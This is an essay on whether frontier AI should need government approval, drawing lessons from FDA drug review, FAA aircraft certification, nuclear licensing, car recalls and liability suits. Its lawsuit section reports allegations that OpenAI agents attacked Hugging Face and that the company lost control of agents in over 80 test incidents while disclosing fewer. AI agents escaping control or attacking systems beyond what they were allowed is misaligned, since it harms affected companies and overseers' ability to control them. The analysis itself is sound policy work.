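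*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval of frontier AI, cites drugs and aircraft as successes. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes another paper that adds power generation and banking. These industries have more mixed records than such lists suggest.

### Drugs

Before 1962, the FDA had up to 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. Amendments passed that year removed the time limit, required proof that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

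The number of new drugs then fell sharply. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted an average of 41.5 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A statistical model of the earlier period predicted about 41 a year for the later one. The decline was much steeper than in Britain. Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs, even after subtracting the money they saved by no longer buying drugs that didn't work.

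The model is based on only 15 years of data, so its exact prediction deserves little weight, but the comparison with Britain makes it unlikely that the whole decline was a coincidence. A more serious limitation is that the paper leaves out drug safety, since safety is the main reason people want compulsory approval for AI.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA kept it off the US market under the law in force before the 1962 amendments, though people often credit the amendments with protecting Americans. In its magazine *Regulation*, the Cato Institute (2024) notes that the FDA had only delayed the drug, not rejected it, and quotes researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have stopped it either, because the usual animal tests could have missed the danger.

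If so, Americans were safe because the FDA was still asking questions when the evidence arrived from Europe. Such a delay helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. An American AI model usually has no earlier release abroad to learn from, so a reviewer would have to produce the evidence, for example by releasing the model to a small group first.

More recent research suggests that how a regulator speeds up approval matters. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA has agreed to review deadlines. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew at about 56,000 years of life at most.

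The deadlines themselves may have done harm. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study, led by Carpenter, of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. Those percentages represent only about 14 drugs and six or seven drugs, respectively, and the difficult cases may simply have taken longer to review. Still, the safest way to shorten an AI review is probably to pay for more reviewers rather than rush an understaffed team.

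The FDA can also move fast in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that its accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

Under both drug approval and the AI proposals, the company knows far more about its product than anyone else and must pay for the tests. But developers change their models constantly, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. A drug trial can also follow thousands of patients who respond independently, while every copy of a model may fail in the same way.

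### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in the plane. The FAA delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, because they know the design and the agency can't hire enough engineers. A regulator for frontier AI would have the same problem.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a failure within about four seconds. A House investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012. It also found that in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of those who answered reported undue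 pressure.

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix there might be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let airlines keep flying it, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The power to withdraw an approval is of little use if officials are reluctant to admit the approval was a mistake.

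Even so, certification is part of a system that has made flying very safe. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Aircraft certifiers also have a way to estimate the odds of very rare failures, which AI reviewers lack. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

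MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, relied on one sensor at a time, so it lacked the protection of redundancy. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates that a reviewer could multiply to estimate the overall risk. Until researchers find some equivalent, a regulator reviewing AI models could follow the FAA's procedures but could not be as confident in the results.

### Nuclear reactors

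The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before anyone builds or runs it. This approval process is the closest match to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would put both the training and release of a model under federal control.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also shows how slow approval can become. It approved no new power reactors for construction from 1978 until 2012, although other causes, including high interest rates, weak demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, were at least as important. NuScale's small reactor is a clearer example of how long and expensive review can be. The company applied for certification of the design at the end of 2016 and says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. Certification took effect in early 2023, about six years later, a period in which several generations of AI models could be released. By then, NuScale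 had already applied for approval of a more powerful version.

Going without a technology can also kill people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution from the fossil-fuel power stations that replaced them. Germany closed its plants by political decision, not through slow licensing, but the study shows how large such hidden harms can be.

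Risk measurement is more settled for reactors than for AI, but officials began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, long before the first full estimate of the odds of an accident came out in 1975. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for that study's summary, and two months later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Early regulators couldn't calculate the risk, so they required strong containment buildings and distance from cities. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and the public received very little radiation.

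An AI regulator could likewise require secure test environments and gradual releases before it had good tests of the models themselves. But unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied and moved, so containment protects the public only until the developer releases the model.

### Cars

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards and can sell them without federal permission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect.

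In 2015 the agency estimated that car safety technology, much of it required by these standards, had saved about 614,000 American lives from 1960 to 2012. The agency was judging its own work, and seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved, which also depended on state laws requiring people to wear them. But even a much lower figure would show that binding rules can save many lives without requiring approval before sale.

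The weakness is that people may die before a recall. General Motors fitted millions of cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of problems with the switch for about a decade before the 2014 recall, and the company accepted 124 claims for deaths.

An approval might not have caught the problem either. Car emissions are an exception to self-certification, because the Environmental Protection Agency has to approve each model before sale. The agency had approved Volkswagen diesels rigged to pass emissions tests, and outside researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

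AI developers that run models on their own servers can recall them faster than any carmaker can recall cars. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 by sending them new software, though regulators later investigated whether the fix was good enough. Fast recalls make the car system a good match for harms that are frequent, limited and fixable, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account, but it is a poor match for a single catastrophe or for open-weight models. Crash tests are also far more settled than AI tests. A regulator can specify the speed of the car and the forces on the dummy, but has no comparable test for whether a model will deceive its operator.

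### Lawsuits instead of approval

The government could also let developers release models without approval and make them pay for any harm the models cause. This wouldn't delay safe models, and nobody would have to predict the danger.

California is trying a version of it. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

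OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court accepted a count of some 240,000 violations when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

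The more ambitious claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the whole community shares. If the court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change how it develops models. Such an order would cover models that the company uses only internally, which a rule about releases would miss. But a judge without a laboratory would then be writing safety rules for one company, while its competitors carried on as before. The case could also take a very long time. California counties and cities sued paint makers over lead paint on the same theory in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

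Ordinary damages would do little in a case like this. Hugging Face said the attackers had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or data. Courts compensate people for harm that happened, not for harm that could have happened, so a company that nearly causes a disaster may owe almost nothing. If the disaster does happen, the company may be unable to pay.

It can also be hard to prove who was at fault. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how a court would separate a flaw in a model from a mistake by the business that used it. Florida, which sued OpenAI before California did, included a claim of strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but the plaintiff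 still has to show that the product caused the harm.

The best evidence for liability comes from the study of medical devices. When the FDA moved devices from its middle risk class to its lowest, manufacturers lost a legal defense they had gained by complying with the stricter rules. Serious injuries and malfunctions fell, mostly at larger companies, which couldn't escape big damages through bankruptcy. But these were familiar, low-risk products such as ventilator tubing. People are still discovering how frontier AI fails, and Rogers finds that relaxing review of a product at that early stage can increase the risk.

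Approval can also weaken liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks many lawsuits under state law. If Congress required approval for AI models, it would need to say clearly whether victims could still sue an approved developer. Otherwise, they might lose their claims because of a reviewer's mistake.

US nuclear plants must have both a license and insurance. Each plant carries $500 million of coverage, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care how safely the others operate. Five AI developers could set up a similar pool, but each would have to commit more than $3 billion to match that total.
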